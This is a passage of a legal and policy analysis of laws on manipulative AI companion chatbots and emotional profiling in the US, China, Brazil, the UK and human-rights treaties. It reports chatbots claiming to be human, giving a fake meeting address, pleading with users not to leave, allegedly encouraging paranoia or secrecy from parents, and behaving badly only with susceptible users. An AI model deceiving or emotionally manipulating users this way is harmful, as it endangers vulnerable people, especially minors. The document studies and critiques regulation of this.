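
The United States has no counterpart to the DSA and no general federal privacy law. Congress has instead protected particular kinds of data, such as medical records and information that websites collect from children under 13. About 20 states have broader privacy laws, and a few protect data from the nervous system. But in most of the country, a company does not need a legal basis to infer an adult's mood from a chat, though it would need one under the GDPR. The main limits on what the company does next come from consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and every state has a similar ban.

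### Deceptive or unfair

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC need not prove intent. If a company aims a practice at a group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

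This covers an insurance chatbot that invents a breakage rate and probably a shopping assistant that hides its sponsor, but not a chatbot that frightens a customer with true stories.

Such a chatbot would have to be unfair, which under the Act means that the practice meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
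- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The US ban on unfair practices is broader in one respect than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. A hidden sponsor that cost each of ten million shoppers €5 could therefore qualify. But under the same statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A company could also argue that users can avoid an AI companion's pleading by closing the app, though that argument is weaker when the company uses an emotional profile the user does not know about.

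The FTC can order companies to stop violating Section 5, but it usually cannot fine them for a first violation unless they have also broken a more specific rule.

### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC asked, among other things, how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The resolution authorising the inquiry also covers how companies test for negative effects before and after release.

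The orders support a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In June 2026 the FTC had not yet published its report, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, signalled a cautious approach to enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). He said the agency had picked only a few firms because it did not want to describe an industry that had already changed (MLex, 2026).

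The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes its demands for information in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, but the first reports did not specify the conduct under examination.

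### Twelve state laws on companion chatbots

States have moved faster, and by September 2026 twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws.

| Requirement | States | Main differences |
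|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All 12 | Some require one notice at the start, others repeated notices. Washington also requires providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. |
| Detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help | All 12 | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for users with repeated or severe signs. |
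| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island | Most require reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards for engagement, emotional manipulation and dependency. |

Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship with the user over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, which would include a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. The broader definition fits the evidence better, since people can become attached to a general-purpose chatbot without looking for a companion.

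The protections for minors usually apply only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado requires providers to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this where the chatbot might produce sexual material. Without such a duty, a company has an incentive not to find out whether its users are minors.

Connecticut has the strictest standard. Providers may not offer a companion chatbot to minors there if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if a user tries hard enough, so much will depend on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable". A duty to take reasonable measures is easier to meet, but it leaves more room to argue about what was reasonable.

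New York's 2025 law gives users of all ages limited protection. According to the New York State Senate, it requires, besides the crisis protocol, a reminder that the user is not talking to a human, at least once a day and during chats of more than three hours. California's law lets people who suffer an injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement there does not depend on the attorney general's budget.

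### New York's list of forbidden behaviour

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much more detailed law, S9051B. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Several of them match practices that researchers have tested:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions
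- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting replies as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help

The other five concern deception about the chatbot being a machine, encouragement of self-harm or drug use, sexual material, putting engagement ahead of safety, and any further companionship features the attorney general adds by regulation.

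New York's attorney general does not have to show that a child was harmed or even influenced. An AI companion breaks the law by telling a 15-year-old "I exist only for you, please don't go", so conversations with simulated users could be enough to prove a violation. The law also forbids "I'll miss you" whether it is manipulative or polite, which avoids the difficulty of telling the two apart.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language. It exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other subjects. Companies must check a user's age before offering any of the listed features, and may take the user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer at least one way to check age that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous. An adult who refuses the check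 gets the restricted version.

Penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that a company might have to shut the chatbot down.

Business groups object to the law's breadth. Before the bill passed, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that it would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring and special-education tools that use emotion to motivate pupils. It wanted the age limit set at 13 instead of 18, and warned that teenagers might turn to foreign companion apps outside American jurisdiction. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State objected that the definition covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

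Part of this criticism still applies to the final text. The law does not define flattery, so an AI tutor might break it by telling a pupil "lovely opening paragraph" or by offering an opinion on a poem. Defining sycophancy as agreement or praise at the expense of accuracy would still allow honest encouragement. The attorney general can make rules to clarify the law, but has little time before January.

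A more serious flaw is that the memory limit has no safety exception, even for a child's earlier mention of suicide. The similar limit in the EU's proposed KIDS Act has one. Companies might argue that the 2025 law's crisis protocol implies an exception, since S9051B leaves that law in place, but legislators should settle the question explicitly.

### Audits and addictive feeds

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two further laws in September 2026. Chatbot developers must publish a yearly assessment of risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Auditors can look for harms that legislators did not think to list. But they would need to simulate vulnerable children, because a chatbot can learn to misbehave with susceptible users only, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

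The other law bans addictive features on social media for users under 16. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act of 2024 restricts algorithmic feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The state also requires warning labels on platforms with addictive feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll, according to Orleans Hub's *NY will require warning labels on social media platforms for young users* (2025). The labels are likely to achieve the least, because "Sponsored" labels on books and general warnings about biased autocomplete did little to change what people thought or chose.

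### Suing over a design

Injured users and state attorneys general have also sued. One obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. In the social-media addiction cases, lawyers have therefore challenged the products' design: infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks. They mainly argue negligence and failure to warn.

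In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer law, in a case largely about misleading the public on child safety. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

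The Los Angeles verdict matters because thousands of similar claims are pending and it shows that a jury can accept the design theory. It is weaker evidence about feeds in general, because a jury decides whether a design was a substantial cause of one person's injuries, not how often feeds harm other teenagers.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia made similar legal claims about a chatbot. She sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had held sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In his final moments, it told him to "come home to me as soon as possible", according to Newser's *Google to Settle Suit Alleging Chatbot Pushed Teen to Suicide*. The claims in this and related cases included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, Fortune (2026) reports.

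In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle, without admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, and no appeal court ruled on the legal theories.

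CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company then put its users' conversations up for sale with the rest of the business. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) says the sale covers more than 21 million American accounts and includes the risk scores the company assigned to users it flagged. Some children had told "therapist" chatbots about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

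Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms. They argue that state law bars the sale of such data, and California's attorney general says the company had promised users not to sell it. On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million from Smirks and Pangs, a company formed in November whose financial backer it had asked to keep secret. Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), describes the new owner as committed to its safety standards. But the agreement filed in November did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. The states are pressing their objections before a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

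The dispute shows that, without a general privacy law, the privacy of adults' conversations can depend mainly on a patchwork of state laws and the company's own promises.

Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws in October 2026, in the largest case against a chatbot company. They allege that ChatGPT hurt children and that OpenAI deceived adults about it. Iowa accuses ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others, while Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends, according to Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving the model. The states have yet to prove these claims. One advantage of their deception claim over a wrongful-death suit is that it can rest on what OpenAI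 told the public, without proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### Is a feed or a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Companies argue that many of these laws violate the First Amendment, which prevents government from restricting speech without strong reasons. They compare ranking a feed to choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page, and so see a law against personalised feeds as government interference in editorial decisions.

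In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court partly accepted the comparison. It indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own content standards. It left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is also expression. X's formula is hard to classify because its predictions come from users' behaviour, but the company chooses how much a reply or a report counts.

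In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's earlier law on personalised feeds for minors. It reasoned that some feeds may be expressive and others not, so the industry could not have the whole law struck down at once. But it blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. California's new ban for under-16s will probably face the same arguments.

Arguing that its feed is its own speech can also hurt a company, because it then becomes harder to blame users for the content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it from a suit over a ten-year-old's death.

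Chatbots raise the First Amendment question in a new form because no person writes each reply. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The case has since settled, so the court will not rule more fully on the question. The better argument for protecting chatbot output is that users may have a right to receive information, even if the program has no right to speak.

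New York's S9051B looks vulnerable to that argument because it bans replies according to what they express. A ban on claiming to be human is much easier to defend than a ban on presenting any opinion to a 17-year-old, since government can generally prohibit misleading commercial claims. A law would also be easier to defend in court if it regulated what a company rewards in training, or required the company to stop sending messages once a user has said goodbye.

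### The federal push against state laws

The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Miller and Swift report that by June 2026 attempts to block the states were faltering.

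*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the think tank ITIF, makes the practical case against state regulation. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and Ambrose argues that complying with conflicting versions could cost companies money without making children safer. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. The differences between Connecticut's standard and its neighbours' support the complaint about conflicting laws. But a single federal law would solve that problem only if it contained its own protections, and Congress has not passed one.

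Trump's order also said that the federal law proposed by the administration should not override state child-safety laws. If Congress followed that plan, the law could still override state protections for adults.

### China, Brazil and the United Kingdom

China regulates companion chatbots for adults as well as children. Its interim measures on human-like interactive AI, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies, have applied since 15 July 2026. They prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

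The draft of December 2025 required companies to estimate users' emotions and dependence, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours. EU law, by contrast, restricts emotion inference in some settings. Estimating users' emotions and dependence might help someone in crisis, but it would also produce many false alarms and a large store of intimate data. The draft also banned content that endangers national security, so the system that protects users from a company's influence would also strengthen the state's influence over them.

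Brazil's Law 15.211 of 2025, known as the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, has applied since March 2026 to digital services that minors are likely to use. Article 22 bans the use of profiling or emotional analysis to target advertising at anyone under 18. The law gives adults no equivalent protection. The ban on emotional analysis is not limited to biometric data, so it should cover a platform that infers sadness from a teenager's messages and targets ads accordingly, which the EU AI Act's emotion rules do not cover. The ban applies whether or not the inference is accurate or the teenager buys anything.

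The UK relies on two broader laws. One, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, bans misleading and aggressive selling, much like the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It lets the competition authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The Act's definition of vulnerability includes a consumer's circumstances as well as age, health and credulity, so it could cover a customer who has just lost a job, and perhaps one who has recently been bereaved. The EU has proposed a similar extension but has not adopted it.

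The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms and search engines to protect children from harmful material, including by changing what their feeds recommend. The Act deals mainly with content, so it is poorly suited to AI companions that manipulate users through individually kind messages. It also largely excludes chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share material with each other. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but putting emotional pressure on a lonely user rarely involves illegal content.

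### What adults get

The table lists judgements about how these rules would probably apply to an AI companion that pleads with a user who is trying to leave.

| Place | Adult user | User under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Legal unless deceptive or likely to cause substantial injury | Same test, with deception judged from a child's viewpoint if the app targets children |
| Most of the 12 states | Legal, with an AI notice and a crisis protocol | Provider must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
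| New York from January 2027 | Legal after an age check | Banned |
| China | Banned if it manipulates the user into an unreasonable decision | Virtual partners banned altogether |
| Brazil | General consumer law may apply | Services must also be designed to avoid compulsive use |
| UK | Banned if it is aggressive or misleading and likely to change a consumer's decision | Same test, with age counting as a vulnerability |

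Outside China, the law mostly gives adults information and a remedy against deception, while for minors it limits how the systems are designed. A reasonable argument for this is that an adult may want a flattering companion, know what it is, and resent the state for taking it away. But age is a rough guide to who needs protection. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), two US senators who asked the FTC to examine the risks to older people, describe a Mr Wongbandue, whose stroke had reduced his ability to focus. An AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

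Washington's law will require providers to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. In New York, S9051B would not protect users from that claim once they had passed an age check. The chatbot would still remind them daily that they were talking to software, even if it also claimed to be human.

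## Does human-rights law protect the mind from outside influence?

Adults who pass an age check lose most of the protection in New York's chatbot law, but human-rights treaties protect people of all ages. Under an unusually strong rule in these treaties, a government may not interfere with what a person thinks, however good its reasons. International courts have seldom applied that rule, so its limits are unclear.

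### The rights in the treaties

The main global treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966 and more than 170 countries have joined. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe. People who think a government has violated the Convention can complain to the European Court of Human Rights once they have tried their national courts.

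| Article | What it protects | Can a government limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant, 17 | Privacy, family, home and correspondence | Yes, unless the interference is arbitrary or unlawful |
| Covenant, 18(1) | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Not the freedom to think or believe |
| Covenant, 19(1) | Holding opinions without interference | No |
| Convention, 8 | Private and family life, home and correspondence | Yes, if the limit is lawful and proportionate |
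| Convention, 9 | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Only the outward practice of a belief |
| Convention, 10 | Freedom of expression, including holding opinions and receiving information | Yes, if the limit on expression is lawful and proportionate |

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), an official interpretation of Article 18, extends freedom of thought beyond religion to thoughts "on all matters". That would include a person's opinion of a politician or a loan.

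Under the Covenant, governments cannot suspend Article 18 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The Convention lets them suspend Article 9 in an emergency, but only if doing so is consistent with their other obligations under international law. A country that has also joined the Covenant therefore gains little from this power.

### The inner sphere

Lawyers call the private domain of thought and belief the *forum internum*, or inner sphere, as distinct from the outer sphere in which people speak, worship and act. A government can ban a march that endangers the public, but it cannot punish the marchers for their opinions or force them to change their minds. This protection is absolute, so a court that finds an interference with the inner sphere does not consider whether public safety or some other benefit justified it.

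The clearest cases involve people under the state's control. South Korea held Kang Yong-joo in solitary confinement for 13 years under a system that rewarded prisoners for renouncing communism. In 2003 the UN Human Rights Committee found that this violated his freedom of thought and opinion. In *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018), doctors at a public psychiatric hospital pressed a patient to give up beliefs she had taken from the Osho spiritual movement. The European Court of Human Rights treated this psychological pressure on a highly vulnerable person as an interference with her rights under Article 9. Neither body had to decide how much influence is too much for someone who is free to stop using an app.

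The European Court of Human Rights also protects fewer thoughts than the Committee does. According to its *Guide on Article 9 of the Convention*, which the court's staff updated in March 2026, a conviction must reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance" to be protected. In 2021 the court held that a Czech parent's critical opinion of compulsory vaccination did not reach that level, so a preference for one laptop over another is unlikely to.

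In a doctoral thesis on Article 9, Roberts (2019) disputes the usual view that the case law clearly separates an inner sphere with absolute protection from an outer sphere with limited protection.

### When does influence become manipulation?

*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first comprehensive attempt within the UN to explain what that right covers. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to governments but cannot bind them. His report proposes that people have a right not to reveal their thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them impermissibly altered. A possible fourth element is a duty on states to create conditions in which people can think freely, for instance through education and access to information. Critics of this last idea fear governments would use it to justify controlling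 what people read.

The Committee says that nobody can be *compelled* to reveal their thoughts. Emotional profiling can avoid this prohibition, because a company that infers sadness from someone's messages does not compel them to reveal anything. The protection against punishment for one's thoughts may be more useful, because Shaheed considers that it applies whether or not the thought was correctly identified. If an employer used software to guess which workers wanted to join a union and then denied them promotion, workers whom the software had misjudged could complain too.

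Shaheed describes three ways of impermissibly altering thoughts. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification changes the brain directly without free and informed consent, as forced medication can. Manipulation works through a person's own psychological processes, which makes it the hardest to distinguish from ordinary influence. The Covenant's drafters did not intend the ban on coercion to cover "moral or intellectual persuasion", and Shaheed accepts that parents, advertisers and governments influence people all the time. To identify manipulation, he suggests considering four questions:

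- Did the person give free and informed consent?
- Would a reasonable person be aware of the intended influence?
- Is there an imbalance of power, and does the influencer use it to promote one message to the exclusion of others?
- Does the influence intend or cause harm?

Some of the experts Shaheed consulted think manipulation must involve harm, while others think harm only makes it worse. If harm isn't necessary, a shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor could violate the right even when it sells someone a cheap book. The customer has not agreed to the sponsor's influence and is unlikely to notice it, and the assistant controls which books they see. The EU AI Act's ban would usually not apply, because the harm is too small.

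Applying these questions to an AI companion that pleads with a user to stay gives a less certain answer. The user chose the companion and can see the plea, so a complaint would have to rest on power and harm. The Council of Europe's non-binding 2019 declaration on algorithms fits this case better, since it lists exploiting vulnerabilities as a possible form of unacceptable manipulation. But it also lists exploiting cognitive biases, which is broad enough to cover a cafeteria that puts salads at eye level.

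It is also unclear whether an emotion counts as a thought. Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany uses "thought" only for mental products with rich content, not for emotions or preferences. Others reply that emotions are part of thinking because they incline people towards some conclusions. If Farahany is right, an AI companion that makes a user feel guilty alters the user's thoughts only if the guilt changes what the user believes.

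The case law gives little guidance. Shaheed cites a Finnish case to suggest that choosing a child's name can count as thought, but the Strasbourg guide lists the same case among claims that fell outside Article 9.

Some scholars would extend the inner sphere to diaries, search histories and the contents of phones. A man who spends weeks discussing with a chatbot whether to leave his marriage could reasonably say that he did part of his thinking in those conversations. But if they had absolute protection, the police could not read them in a murder investigation, even with a warrant. Shaheed warns of such complications and points out that the right to privacy already partly protects these records.

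### The trouble with an absolute right

Absolute protection gives judges a reason to interpret freedom of thought narrowly. Suppose a state school puts salads at eye level and a pupil complains that this interferes with freedom of thought. If the court agreed, the school could not defend itself by showing that the pupils ate better. Judges who thought the placement was harmless would therefore have to find no interference. After enough decisions like that, the right would cover little beyond forced conversion and re-education camps.

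Courts can often avoid the question. The UN Human Rights Committee has twice declined to consider freedom of thought because it had already found a violation of freedom of expression. Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who made a submission to Shaheed, calls freedom of thought "the only human right without any real application".

Protecting the mind from outside influence also conflicts with other people's freedom of expression, which governments can limit to protect the rights of others. If every emotionally manipulative message violated an absolute right, the listener's right would always override the speaker's, even when the message was a newspaper editorial that played on readers' fears.

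An absolute right can still be workable. The ban on torture and inhuman treatment is also absolute, but the Strasbourg court applies it only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. It judges severity by how long the treatment lasted, its effects on the victim, and the victim's age and health. Judges could similarly use Shaheed's four questions to decide which influence is serious enough to count as manipulation. This approach would suit a case in which a chatbot deliberately fed a user's delusions for months, but it would still leave people unprotected against minor manipulation.

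The right to privacy is more promising for everyday cases. The Strasbourg court interprets private life to include psychological integrity, and because Article 8 allows limits, a court can recognise a modest interference and then ask whether it was justified. The school could defend promoting salads, but a lender would have trouble justifying offers timed to people's distress.

### Can people use these rights against companies?

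The two treaties bind governments, so nobody can take OpenAI or Meta to the Strasbourg court. But Article 2 of the Covenant requires governments to "ensure" people's rights as well as respect them. Ensuring them includes passing any laws needed and providing an effective remedy.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) applies this duty to opinions. It requires governments to protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of opinion, but only to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. It does not specify how far that is.

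The Strasbourg court has enforced a similar duty over privacy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company read an employee's personal messages and dismissed him. The court found that Romania had violated Article 8 because Romanian judges had not properly protected his privacy against his employer's interests.

Someone harmed by an AI companion could try the same route. They would first sue the company under national law and, if they lost, take the government to Strasbourg for failing to protect them. This could take years. Governments also have considerable freedom in how they protect people, so an EU country could point to the AI Act, the GDPR and consumer law as evidence that it had done enough. The user would have to show that these laws left a serious gap or that the national courts had applied them badly.

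Human rights may have more effect when judges review laws or legislators write them. In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions from websites. Shaheed reports that the court considered political microtargeting a threat to ideological freedom, a constitutional principle close to freedom of thought. The ruling removed this permission for all parties, and no voter had to prove that an advertisement had changed their vote.

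The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has also urged governments to prohibit digital practices that manipulate children's thinking, including automated systems that influence their emotions. Its recommendations support laws such as New York's but aren't binding.

Shaheed asks companies to assess whether their products could violate freedom of thought, choose safer alternatives and publish regular reports. These requests rest on UN principles for business that no court enforces directly. Some of his evidence has also weakened. He cites a study in which psychologically tailored advertising affected people's decisions, but Hackenburg and colleagues later found that personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

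### A treaty on AI that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe has also written a treaty on AI and human rights, the AI Framework Convention. It requires governments to respect individual autonomy and to seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. It opened for signature in September 2024, and non-European countries can join.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, and no other signatory had done so by October. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its own member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

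Even when the treaty takes effect, its protection against companies will vary. Its obligations apply fully to public authorities, but each party chooses whether to apply them to private companies or to deal with companies by other suitable means. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, whereas Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. The treaty therefore adds little to existing rules for someone manipulated by a chatbot in the EU.

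### Do people need new rights?

Some scholars think that existing rights are too vague or too narrow to protect the mind. Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire coined the term "cognitive liberty" for a person's right to control their own mental processes. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights:

- cognitive liberty, including the freedom to use or refuse technology that alters the mind
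- mental privacy, against unwanted access to brain data
- mental integrity, against harmful interference with the brain
- psychological continuity, against changes to a person's identity that they did not agree to

People often call these and similar proposals neurorights.

Farahany defends cognitive liberty in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). She would keep freedom of thought absolute but narrow, and add a broader right to mental privacy that governments could limit for good reasons. This answers the problem of the salads and the murder investigation, because judges could protect emotions and preferences, but not absolutely.

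Opponents reply that privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity already cover these interests, and that courts should develop those rights. Bublitz supports stronger legal protection for the mind, but in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) he argued against hastily adopting the new rights that campaigners had proposed. He thought the proposals were poorly defined and treated the brain as more special than it is. Creating new rights could also imply that existing ones do not apply, and would take years of negotiation.

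The opponents of a new right to cognitive liberty have the better argument on manipulation, because judges would still have to separate manipulative messages from persuasive ones. Farahany's argument for a right that allows limits is sound, but Article 8 could already provide much of that protection if courts were willing to use it.

A case in Chile tests both positions. The country amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headband that records the brain's electrical activity, made by the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company kept his recordings on its servers and would not let him export them without a paid licence. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it had anonymised the data.

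In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, and told health and customs officials to examine the device. It held that the company needed specific consent to use the data for research. The court relied on privacy and ordinary principles of consent as well as neurorights (legal protections for the brain and mind), though the case is often called a victory for neurorights. A court applying the GDPR could have reached much the same result without a new right.

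### Why brain data gets the protection

Nobody alleged that Emotiv had used the recordings to influence Girardi, so the judgment did not concern manipulation. Other recent measures also focus on data from the brain and nerves. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added such data to their privacy laws, but Colorado covers it only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's definition excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information".

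Suppose a Californian wears a headband that detects frustration, then tells a chatbot that she cannot sleep because she is worried about her debts. California treats the headband's reading as sensitive because it is neural data. The chatbot's conclusion that she is desperate for money is more likely to be right and more useful to a lender, but it does not get this special protection because it is not neural data. California's general privacy rules still cover it as personal information, as the GDPR would in Europe.

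In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a somewhat broader recommendation on neurotechnology that also addresses some other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. It is not binding, and its subject is still neurotechnology, not chatbots or feeds. Ienca and Farahany have themselves argued, in *Beyond neural data* (2024, with Patrick Magee), that the law should protect what companies infer from other bodily sensors. Their proposal would cover stress inferred from a watch's pulse readings, but not from messages to a chatbot.

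Legislators have a practical reason to protect neural data first. They can define it by the sensor that collects it, and few people wear such sensors. If they gave the same protection to every inference about a person's state of mind, a bookshop might need special permission to notice that a customer buys books on grief. Legislators could avoid this by restricting how companies use such inferences, whatever data they come from. Brazil has done this for children by banning the use of emotional analysis to target advertising at them.
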